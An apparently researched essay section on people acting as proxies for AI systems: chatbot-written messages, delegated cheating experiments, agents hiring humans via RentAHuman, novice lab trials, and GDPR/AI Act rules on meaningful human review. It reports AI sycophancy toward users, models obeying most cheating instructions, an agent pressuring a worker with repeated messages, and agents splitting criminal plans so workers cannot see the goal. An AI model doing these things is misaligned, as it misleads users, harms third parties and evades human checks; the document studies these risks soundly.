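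Suppose Hannah asks a chatbot to write to her landlord about a broken boiler. She glances at the letter and sends it. She doesn't care about the phrasing, but if the letter had threatened to withhold the rent, she would have deleted that line. That evening she asks the chatbot whether to forgive her boyfriend. It advises her to leave him and writes a breakup message, which she sends. If it had advised her to forgive him and written a message saying so, she would have sent that one instead.

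Hannah chose the aim of the boiler letter and would have noticed if the letter departed from it. The chatbot chose both the aim and the words of the message to her boyfriend, and by the proxy test she was its proxy. But she may not have been harmed. If she would have left him anyway after a month's thought, the message fits her values, and Sharma and colleagues would not count her as disempowered.

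Someone can therefore act as a chatbot's proxy for years without harm if its suggestions are good. That would be a reason to trust the chatbot, but not to count its user as a safeguard.

A person can also choose to be a proxy for a while and remain in charge overall. If Hannah decides to follow a chatbot's running plan for six weeks, she may obey it every morning without thinking. But she picked the goal, knows what she has handed over, and can judge the plan by her times at the end. A scripted romance is harder to judge. If it goes well, the other person may have fallen for the chatbot's style, and the user needs more scripts to maintain that style. Sharma and colleagues worry that small departures from a person's values compound until the person is living in circumstances they would not have chosen.

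Users rate these chats highly at the time, so enjoying one does not show that someone would endorse letting a chatbot write their messages or plans. A better sign is that they would still approve after seeing the result and knowing how much the chatbot had decided. Few people will ever check this, but they can ask themselves beforehand what they want to say. If they don't know, the chatbot will choose the aim of the message as well as its wording.

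Arguing with the chatbot is a less reliable safeguard than it seems. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (April 2026) reported that Claude was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree or praise, in 25% of conversations where people sought guidance on relationships. Across all subjects, the rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. A user who objects to a draft may therefore get a new draft that reflects their own first impulse and mistake it for an independent opinion. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes a related failure, in which models gave supportive replies at first, then made the decision themselves as users pressed for a definite answer.

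Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, on invented relationship conversations of this kind, and found that it showed about half as much sycophancy in relationship guidance as the previous version did. Other changes to the model may have contributed. Less sycophancy would improve the suggestions, but a user who sends whatever the chatbot writes would still be acting as its proxy.

Even people who already have a view may send text that misstates it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that readers judged writers' opinions to be more extreme when reading AI-assisted text than when reading the writers' own paragraphs. An instruction to the model did not reliably fix this. The effect fell by 55% when the model generated several drafts and a second model's predictions were used to pick the one that would distort the writer's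 position least.

### Whether an AI's words can feel like one's own

The messages felt alien to the users who said "it wasn't me." *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous draft on the website of the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, presents a theory of the opposite danger, in which people never question an AI's actions because those actions feel so much like their own.

The theory starts from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers's idea that a notebook can function as part of someone's memory if they always have it with them and trust what is in it. The draft extends this from memory to the will. An AI that has learned from years of someone's choices will tend to propose what they would have chosen anyway. In psychological experiments, people feel more in control of an action when choosing it comes easily. A suggestion that fits someone's intentions should therefore feel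 like their own decision, even if they did little to produce it. People usually stop to examine what they are doing only when something seems wrong, so they may not question a harmful suggestion written in a familiar style.

The draft's example is an investor whose trading agent has learned from three years of her transactions. The agent begins to exploit less-informed traders. She can see the trades, but they look like her own good strategy, so she lets them continue.

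Unlike automation bias, this does not depend on believing the machine is accurate. It also gives Bandura's term "proxy agency" a new meaning. Bandura's example is a client who knows her lawyer is acting for her, whereas the draft uses the term for someone who no longer notices that anyone else was involved.

The draft proposes an experiment to distinguish between these explanations. Participants would play a game with an AI that gives no help, offers options, prepares a move for approval, or acts alone. Some would have an AI trained on their own past choices and others a generic one. If the theory is right, people with the generic AI will feel less like the authors of their moves as the AI does more. With the personalised AI, that feeling will hold steady or rise at first, and peak when the AI offers options or prepares a move. If personalisation made no difference to this pattern, the theory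 would be wrong.

The theory remains untested, and the draft reports no data. The draft is also inconsistent about scripted messages. It places the greatest danger where an AI drafts and a person approves, a description that fits such messages well, but it treats writing assistants as lower-risk because the user still publishes the text.

The regretful users do not refute the theory, which concerns people who notice no mismatch. These users spoke up after their messages had failed, when the mismatch had become obvious. People who never notice it would leave no complaint in a transcript, but neither would people who were happy with their messages for good reasons, so counting complaints can't separate the two groups.

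Two experiments on personalisation offer only indirect evidence on the theory, since neither measured whether people felt the advice was their own. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, giving the model personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a model for five days. The model knew nothing about them, remembered their earlier chats, or had a survey-based profile of them. Afterwards, participants chose among unusual uses for a household object that the AI had suggested, including some impossible ones. They believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers.

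This is close to a test that plants errors and measures how often people catch them. People with a personalised model did not accept detectably more of the impossible suggestions than the others did. Those whose model stored information about them may have accepted slightly more of the plausible ones. If both results hold, personalisation makes people more willing to take advice without making them worse at spotting nonsense. But an impossible use for a household object is easier to recognise than a message that will hurt someone, and five days is short compared with the three years in the draft's example.

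### Cheating through a machine, and on a machine's advice

Scripted messages can also change how honestly people behave. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people who hand a task to a machine. In the first, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by exaggerating. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had to have a machine report them and gave it instructions in one of three ways.

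| How the person reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated more when they could benefit from a lie without spelling it out. A person who turns a dial towards profit never has to write "report a six when I roll a two". The dial's five settings between the two extremes, all of which counted as partial cheating, may have encouraged people to cheat. But the results were very similar in a second experiment, where people could choose whether to use the machine at all.

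Later experiments compared language models with human assistants. People wrote the instructions in ordinary language, and in the die-roll task they did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. Human assistants carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 95% of these instructions in the die-roll task and 60% in a task about evading tax. Firm prohibitions in the prompt reduced the models' cheating but usually did not eliminate it.

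The human assistants were humans in the loop in an older sense, because someone else's dishonest plan relied on them to carry it out, and most of them would not fully comply. Replacing them with a machine removes that check. When an AI scripts a conversation, it makes the suggestions and a person carries them out, so it matters whether people also refuse dishonest advice from an AI.

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, tested whether people follow AI advice to lie. The 1,817 participants rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Before reporting, some read advice to be honest or to lie, written by a person or by GPT-J, a language model far weaker than current chatbots. Honest reports would average 3.5. The average report was 3.98 among people who received no advice and 4.59 among those the AI advised to lie, so the exaggeration more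 than doubled, from 0.48 to 1.09. Human advice to lie had the same effect, and telling people that the advice came from an AI made no difference.

Most people still did not follow the advice fully. In an honest group, about 16.7% would report a six. Without advice, 20.7% did, and with the AI's dishonest advice, 32.4% did. Assuming everyone else reported a six only when they rolled one, the share who would claim a six whatever they rolled rose from about 5% to 19%. That leaves about four in five who would not tell the full lie, though some of them probably told smaller ones.

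The advice to be honest had no effect. Participants who read it reported an average of 4.00, still above the 3.5 expected from honest reports. As a group, participants responded only to the dishonest advice, which paid more, whereas a proxy would have followed either kind. This suggests that they used the advice as an excuse. Those who had read dishonest advice rated lying as easier to justify, but participants who knew where their advice came from still held themselves mainly responsible for what they reported, whether the adviser was a person or an AI.

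Like the people with the dial, someone who asks a chatbot to "get her to reply" sets a goal and leaves the method open. If the chatbot proposes a white lie about a cancelled dinner, the user can benefit from a lie they didn't think of. But unlike the people with the dial, they see the method before it takes effect and must send the lie themselves. That should make it harder to avoid responsibility, provided they read the message. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that let people claim not to know how a machine will carry out their wishes. A chatbot could follow this advice by asking what the user honestly wants to tell the other person before it writes anything. Users may find the question more annoying than a finished script and give the chatbot fewer thumbs up.

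## People who speak an AI's words, run its errands or follow its laboratory instructions

A person who repeats an AI's words aloud as they come through an earpiece is close to a pure proxy, because they barely have time to check the words first, whereas someone who has a chatbot write a text message can still read it before sending it. Psychologists call repeating speech while listening to it speech shadowing. Practised shadowers can speak as little as a few hundred milliseconds behind their source, so they start a sentence before they know how it ends.

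### Speaking a chatbot's words

In the late 1970s the psychologist Stanley Milgram used speech shadowing to let one person talk through another. He called the pair a "cyranoid", after Cyrano de Bergerac, who tells another man what to say to a woman. When Milgram spoke through 11- and 12-year-old children in interviews with teachers, none of the teachers noticed. In *A truly human interface* (2015), Corti and Gillespie replaced the hidden speaker with a chatbot and called the result an "echoborg".

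In three experiments, participants had ten-minute conversations with a chatbot. Some read its replies on a screen, and others heard them from a trained graduate student who sat about six feet away and said only what came through her earpiece.

| What the researchers told participants | What the researchers counted | Replies on a screen | Replies spoken by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of your two partners is a chatbot | Participants who correctly picked out the human | 21 of 21 | 18 of 20 |
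| Your partner is either passing on a chatbot's words or pretending to be a chatbot | Participants who thought a person was pretending | 11 of 30 | 22 of 28 |
| Your partner is another participant | Participants who felt they had talked to a machine | 14 of 21 | 3 of 20 |

In the first experiment, participants knew that the two people in front of them were only passing on words, and they could compare the chatbot with a real human. Hearing the chatbot through a person made no significant difference to their verdicts, although they rated the chatbot more human-like (4.1 out of 10, compared with 2.1 on the screen).

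In the second experiment, a chatbot always supplied the words, but 37% of those who read the replies and 79% of those who heard a person speak them wrongly thought a person was pretending.

The third experiment came closest to everyday life, because nobody mentioned chatbots beforehand. Two-thirds of the readers felt they had talked to a machine, compared with 15% of the listeners. The listeners still found the conversation strange, but they attributed this to the person in front of them. Fifteen of the 20 suspected that their partner was acting or following a script, and some guessed that the study was about shyness or disability. The listeners also felt less comfortable than the readers did.

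These were small experiments, and people who know they are in a study may be quick to suspect acting. The chatbots (Cleverbot, Mitsuku and Rose) were also far weaker than today's language models and could not sustain an ordinary conversation for long. With a current model, the gap in the third experiment would probably shrink, because fewer readers would suspect a machine. The first experiment gives some support for this, since participants rated the real human about equally human-like on a screen and through a human speaker. A body therefore seems to add little when the words are already convincing. A human speaker could still deliver a model's words where a screen could not, such as in a meeting, and listeners there would have less reason than study participants to suspect a script.

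Corti and Gillespie studied the listeners. Because the speakers had agreed in advance to say whatever they heard, the results can't show whether an ordinary person would refuse to say something cruel or false. They do show that a human speaker can remove a safeguard on the listener's side, since listeners who don't suspect a machine have no reason to be extra cautious about its words.

### Spreading text for a chatbot persona

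Other people pass on an AI's words in writing, without pay. In her 2025 essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez described users who became attached to a chatbot persona and began posting for it. They shared manifestos the chatbot had written, along with prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots.

Lopez's evidence is anecdotal because it comes from public posts, which can show that such users exist but not how common they are. The posts also don't show what the users would have refused to share. Someone who believes in a manifesto and would have deleted one they disliked is a supporter of its message rather than a proxy. A chatbot's text can spread the way a chain letter does, through instructions to copy it.

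### Running errands for an agent

An AI agent that needs something done in the physical world can hire a person through RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened for this purpose in February 2026. According to RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, the client describes the task, the place and the proof required, such as a photograph. The client then picks a worker or lets an agent pick one. The platform holds the money until the client has checked the proof and approved the work.

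Agents can connect to the platform directly, so there may be no person on the client's side who looks at the job. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) analysed 303 listings that were public on 20 February. One account posted 20 of them, typically 28 seconds apart. Another automated system posted seven listings that paid people to phone an organisation and send the answers to a web address, where software could collect them.

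Workers see the task but often not the reason for it. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a listing that paid €9 for walking slowly in circles outside the city hall in Porto for ten minutes and filming it. Someone did it, though the listing gave no purpose. Workers also can't rely on the platform to tell them whether a person or an AI is asking. In Mehta and Deshkumar's data, 300 of the 303 listings were labelled "human", including all 99 posted through software connections. Some of those 99 labels may have been right, since people can use these connections too.

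Noema describes this as a change from being "in the loop" to being "on call". A clinician who signs off on a treatment plan has authority over it. When an agent sends a clinician to check for a fever, the clinician is doing the job of a thermometer. The agent decides what to do with the reading, and the clinician may never find out what it decided.

Agents can also be persistent. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how WIRED reporter Reece Rogers hesitated over an agent's offer of $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material for an AI startup. The agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. A human client might have given up sooner, and a worker who needs the money may find it hard to keep saying no.

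### Why splitting a job defeats the worker's judgement

Some listings are suspicious enough for a worker to refuse. Mehta and Deshkumar found one that offered $60 an hour to represent another person's profile in job interviews and asked for discretion. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments on delegated cheating, most human assistants would not fully carry out an instruction to cheat. They could object because the instruction itself was dishonest.

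An agent with a large goal will usually break it into smaller tasks, each of which may look harmless even if the goal is not. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that an agent could organise a crime this way through workers who never learn what they are part of. The agent could do this without trying to deceive anyone, because dividing up the work is efficient.

A simple model shows how much the worker loses. Let *o* be the odds that a job is criminal before anyone looks at its parts. Suppose each part is *r* times as common in criminal jobs as in innocent ones, and that the parts are independent pieces of evidence. For someone who has seen *k* parts, the odds that the job is criminal are then

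*o* × *rᵏ*

The table assumes that one job in 10,000 is criminal, that each job has five parts, and that *r* is 5.

| Parts a person sees | Probability that the job is criminal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 2 | 0.25% |
| 3 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 24% |

Someone who saw all five parts would have good reason to ask questions. A worker who sees only one part would turn away about 2,000 innocent clients for each criminal if they refused every such task. Accepting the task is reasonable, so more careful workers would not solve the problem. Like the officers who approved the Minab strike, these workers can say no but lack the information to know when they should. They may refuse an openly criminal task and still be proxies for the plan as a whole.

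English criminal law calls such a person an "innocent agent", someone who carries out the physical act of a crime without knowing what it is. Krook cites an old case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some of it and handed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife, who knew nothing about the poison. A hired worker could have the same defence, but one who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking might lose it.

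The next legal question is who set the plan in motion. If a user told the agent to commit the crime, that user is liable. If the user asked for something legal and the agent chose a criminal way to achieve it, there may be nobody with the required intent. Krook therefore proposes strict liability, which would make users and workers liable for well-known risks whatever they intended. This makes more sense for users, who know the goal and can limit what the agent may do, than for workers, who usually can't see the dangers.

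The platform can more easily notice a pattern, because it can compare everything an account posts. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules, such as searching for requests to create accounts or to move the conversation elsewhere. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with only one false alarm. But they wrote the rules after labelling the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. The rules also check each listing separately, so they would miss a plan whose parts all look innocent. Even a platform that compared listings could not see the parts an agent posted on another site.

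### How much hiring agents really did in 2026

RentAHuman's website advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found only 779 task listings there on 31 May, or about one for every thousand profiles. Of these listings, 404 were marked "cancelled". 676 were labelled "human" and 72 were labelled as an agent's or bot's, with those 72 posted under only 20 names. One competing site had a single listing that day and another had none.

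Nobody can tell from these figures how many tasks an AI chose to post on its own. Users or the platform assign the labels, and Mehta and Deshkumar's results show how unreliable those labels can be. In February, about a third of listings came through software connections, but a person may have decided what some of them said. RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. One of them, a Hungarian artist, paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job."

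Workers' accounts are consistent with this. Rogers offered his services for $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him, and he earned nothing in two days even after applying for jobs himself. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) reports that none of four people who advertised on the site had received a task from an AI, and that some work went unpaid. According to Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026), Gizmodo found at the launch that only a fraction of the people who had signed up had connected the digital wallet they needed to be paid, and that one of the "real companies" Liteplo said were using the site was his own employer.

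So agents hired few people through this site in 2026, and much of what they or their owners paid for was publicity. The counts leave out agents that use ordinary freelance platforms through their owners' accounts. They also leave out people who help an agent without being hired. For example, Noema mentions an agent that reportedly phoned more than 80 restaurants and asked the people who answered about ingredients.

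Physical action was required in 75% of the listings with an agent or bot label, compared with 45% of the others. YeckehZaare treats such differences as a hypothesis because so few names account for the agents' listings. No one has measured how often workers refuse harmful tasks. A listing may have been cancelled because workers refused it, or equally because the client changed their mind.

### Following an AI's instructions in a laboratory

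Almost anyone can deliver flowers or walk in circles, but laboratory work takes skill, and a willing person who lacks it may still be unable to carry out an AI's instructions.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without an instructor in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks stood in for skills needed to produce a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

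Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, as did five without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but nine successes are too few to show that AI made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

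The researchers tracked 22 steps, and more people in the AI group completed each of them except one. In an analysis they added afterwards, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. AI probably helped novices to start and to make more progress, but rarely to finish.

Most participants could not turn the AI's suggestions into finished work. They had agreed to do the tasks and had no reason to refuse a suggestion, so their judgement about whether to follow it played little part in these failures. Some of what they needed is hard to learn from text, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. On one task the models often gave wrong answers, and Hong and colleagues suggest novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. People with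 AI asked for their first materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

A novice who misses an AI's mistake in the laboratory usually just ends up with a failed experiment, whereas a physician who misses one may harm a patient. A novice's inability to judge the AI can therefore protect other people, but only while the AI makes mistakes. The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and current ones are much more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. Manual skill may be a more lasting obstacle, although they expect that better ways of showing people what to do, such as augmented reality, could make AI more useful to novices.

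A novice would also fail at a useful experiment about as often as at an equally difficult dangerous one, much as Peter, the accounts clerk, refused payments at random. Lack of skill is no longer an obstacle when an experienced biologist follows the instructions, and the biologist can also correct the AI's mistakes.

A person who wants to do harm would reject a harmless suggestion and ask for another, so they are not a proxy. Their judgement affects the outcome by making the harm more likely. They may meet all of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight except fitting intentions. An AI's inability to act in the physical world without a person is no protection when that person wants to do harm.

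The check then has to come from somewhere else, such as a model that refuses to help or another person whose cooperation the plan requires. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, so participants in their trial didn't have to order from a supplier who might have asked what the order was for. A supplier who doesn't share the buyer's aim could be a real safeguard if the order reveals enough of the plan to raise suspicion.

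## Credit scores and the law: when a suggestion counts as the decision

A person's legal rights can depend on whether someone else is a proxy. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

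Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a clerk's automatic approval were enough to make a decision human, any company could avoid the article by having a clerk confirm every refusal its software proposes. Courts and legislators have therefore had to work out how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated.

### The SCHUFA case

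SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts how likely people are to repay a loan. It groups each person with others who have similar characteristics, calculates a score from how that group behaved, and sends the score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

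OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who sided with SCHUFA. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. The CJEU ruled in December 2023 that it can be (*Case C‑634/21*, 2023).

The Court divided Article 22 into three conditions. First, there must be a decision, a word the Court read broadly enough to include calculating someone's creditworthiness. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that the score did. Third, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. Here the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. A score that plays such a "determining role" is itself the automated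 decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the duty to explain the score would have fallen on the lender, which did not understand it, rather than on SCHUFA, which did. OQ could not have obtained an explanation from either. The Court saw this narrower reading as a way of circumventing Article 22.

The ruling means that producing a score of this kind is unlawful unless an exception in Article 22 applies. It did not outlaw credit scores altogether or get OQ a loan. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provides such an exception. That court seriously doubted that it does, because the German provision regulates how businesses use scores but not how agencies produce them.

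### How close this comes to the proxy test

A loan officer who refuses everyone with a low score, whatever else is in the file, is a proxy for the score. The CJEU in effect ignored such an officer and treated the machine's output as the decision. This is a legal version of the proxy test, but it rested on different evidence. The proxy test concerns what the officer would do with a bad suggestion. The Wiesbaden court had found only that lenders nearly always follow a low score, which doesn't show that they would follow a wrong one, because a low score may be correct.

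Suppose 1,000 people with low scores apply to each of two banks, and in 20 cases at each bank SCHUFA has confused the applicant with someone of the same name. The officer at the first bank compares SCHUFA's entries with the applicants' papers, finds all 20 mistakes and lends only to those people. The officer at the second bank lends only to 20 acquaintances, none of whom SCHUFA had confused with someone else. Both banks refuse 98% of low scorers, which is "in almost all cases", but only the first bank's officer caught SCHUFA's mistakes.

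This matters less for Article 22 than it would for safety. The 980 people the first bank refused still have good reason to want an explanation of their scores, and the ruling helps them get one.

A high refusal rate also doesn't prove that the score made a difference. A very selective bank might refuse 98% of people with low scores and 97% of everyone else. Finding out how strongly a lender relies on a score would require comparing otherwise similar applicants with different scores. The CJEU did not need to do this because the question it received already assumed strong reliance. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score's status as a decision therefore depends on a factual finding about what lenders do.

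The ruling gives no threshold for strong reliance, so a bank that departs from one low score in ten might still qualify while one that departs from one in three might not. The score's legal status could also depend on who receives it. If SCHUFA sends the same score to a bank that always follows it and to a phone company that treats it as one factor among many, the wording of the ruling suggests that only the first transaction involves an automated decision by SCHUFA. SCHUFA may not know how each customer uses the score.

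Lenders may also treat high and low scores differently. Someone with an excellent score but no income will probably not get a mortgage, so a loan officer can act as a proxy when refusing loans but use real judgement when approving them. Because the case concerned the company that produced the score, the Court did not need to say what a loan officer would have to do for the final decision to count as human.

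### What the Dutch courts expected of Uber's reviewers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had dealt with that problem eight months earlier, in a case about four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then took the final step. Uber's internal protocols required them to examine facts besides the software's output.

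For three of the drivers, the court found that the decision was still solely automated. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the outcome, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. TaxiPoint reports that the staff worked in Krakow and that Uber had not made their qualifications clear. The court did not consider the staff's role "much more than a purely symbolic act". The EU agency Eurofound reports in its summary, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, that the court rejected Uber's attempt to rely on a "human in the loop".

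The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver in person before closing the account. The court thought the interview made real human intervention plausible enough.

An interview is worth looking for because it can give the reviewer information the software lacks, as Ruth's phone call to the supplier did in the accounts office. But a reviewer can listen for half an hour and still do what the software recommended. The interview shows that the reviewer could have learned of a mistake, but not whether they would have acted on it. The court's treatment of the other three drivers is more useful as a general rule. A company that claims a human decided has to explain what the human did, and written instructions to think independently are not enough.

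The court also ruled on Ola, another ride-hailing company, on the same day. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Ola's drivers had asked for information about automated decisions, including the "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" that the company kept on them. The court treated the calculation of fraud scores as automated decision-making, so it applied Article 22 to a score before the CJEU did.

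The Dutch data protection authority's July 2025 guidance on meaningful human review requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm never received (Digital Policy Alert, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*). In August 2026 the authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automatically suspending drivers suspected of fraud, and for suspending or permanently removing drivers with low ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, cites a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber plans to appeal, and told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that its policies include human review (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, 2026).

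By the regulator's account, the case that led to the fine involved no human reviewer, so it offers little guidance on how much review is enough. In a pending Dutch collective action, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the claimant argues that Uber also breaches Article 22 when software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. If the claim succeeds, Uber could hardly solve the problem by adding reviewers, because nobody can study each ride offer in the moments before a driver receives it.

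### The British and Arizonan tests

The UK inherited Article 22 and replaced it in February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The Act sets no threshold for how much profiling is too much. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations on what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case. These regulations could give companies a clear standard or let a government treat a very thin review as sufficient.

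In Britain, it now matters less whether a suggestion counts as the decision. An organisation may generally leave a significant decision to software as long as it informs the person, hears their objections and gives them access to a human who can intervene. Tighter restrictions apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. People have lost a default protection against automated decisions, but companies have less reason to employ someone just to click "confirm".

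The human whom people can ask for afterwards might be a proxy too. A reviewer who sees only the original score and recommendation will probably reach the same result. Many people will never ask for a review. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* cites a survey in which almost 40% of people in the Netherlands didn't know they could ask for a human to step in.

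The same Act sets a much weaker test for the British intelligence services. A decision counts as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Ines, the accounts clerk who releases every payment the system marks as ready, has that opportunity every time. Her approvals would count as human decisions under this test, though probably not under the general one.

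Arizona took another approach for health insurance with *House Bill 2175* (2025), which has applied since 1 July 2026. Before an insurer refuses a claim or a prior authorisation request as not medically necessary, its medical director must review the refusal individually. The director must use "independent medical judgment" and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

The law never mentions AI, although the Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) presents it as protection against AI. An earlier version of House Bill 2175 would have banned insurers from using AI at all to refuse such claims. The final wording restricts AI less, but it also applies to a director who copies the opinion of a contractor or a junior colleague.

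The rule covers only refusals, so an insurer may let software approve treatment without review. That is reasonable because an insurer loses money on wrongful approvals and so already has a reason to check for them, whereas most of the harm of a wrongful refusal falls on the patient.

The word "solely" causes trouble here too. A director who reads an AI's recommendation and glances at the first page of the patient's file has not relied solely on the AI. The law sets no minimum time for a review and requires no record of how the director reached the conclusion. A director with 240 refusals to review in an eight-hour day would have two minutes for each, which is rarely enough to study a complicated medical history.

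| Test | Operative words | What the test examines |
|---|---|---|
| CJEU on SCHUFA | "draws strongly" | How far the lender's decision depends on the score |
| Amsterdam court on Uber | "much more than a purely symbolic act" | What the company can show its reviewers did |
| UK, general rule | "no meaningful human involvement" | The person's part in the decision, and the role of profiling |
| UK, intelligence services | "an opportunity" to "accept, reject or influence" | Whether a person could have changed the decision |
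| Arizona | "independent medical judgment" | How the medical director arrived at the refusal |

None of these tests requires anyone to measure how often loan officers catch wrong scores. A lender could measure this by adding invented applicants with wrongly low scores to its officers' files. If the officers approved most of them and still refused applicants who really were bad risks, that would be much better evidence of meaningful involvement than a protocol or a log of signatures.

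### What Article 14 of the AI Act asks for

The GDPR protects a person who faces a particular decision. The EU's AI Act also regulates how companies build the system. Article 14 applies to AI that the Act classifies as high-risk, which includes systems for assessing creditworthiness, choosing job applicants and identifying people, as well as AI in certain products such as medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Depending on the circumstances, the people who do so must be able to:

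- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

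Of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight, the list covers the power to intervene and knowledge well. It does less to address reviewers' exhaustion and nothing to address bonuses that depend on approving quickly, though the employer's duty to support overseers might help with both.

The Act is one of the few laws that name a psychological bias, which is to its credit. But the duty is only to enable overseers "to remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the system. Awareness is a modest protection, given that physicians who had just taken a 20-hour course on AI still did worse when a language model gave them flawed advice. A provider could put a warning about automation bias on every screen, and users might barely read it.

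*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to set a standard for judging whether oversight is effective, or whether an overseer has recognised their own automation bias. An inspector can easily check that a stop button works, but would have to stage a failure to find out whether the person beside it would press it in time.

Article 14 has a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a database. According to the text reproduced by DATUREX, users may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

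Much of the benefit of a second check depends on the two people working "separately". Suppose each person would catch 60% of false matches. If their misses are independent, the two together catch 1 − 0.4² = 84%. If the second person sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match and simply agrees, the figure stays at 60%. The actual figure is likely to fall in between even when the two never speak, because a lookalike who fools one of them will often fool the other. A second check also leads to more correct matches being rejected. If each person wrongly rejects 10% of them, again independently, the pair rejects 19%.

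The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In those cases, only one person might check a match, even though a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

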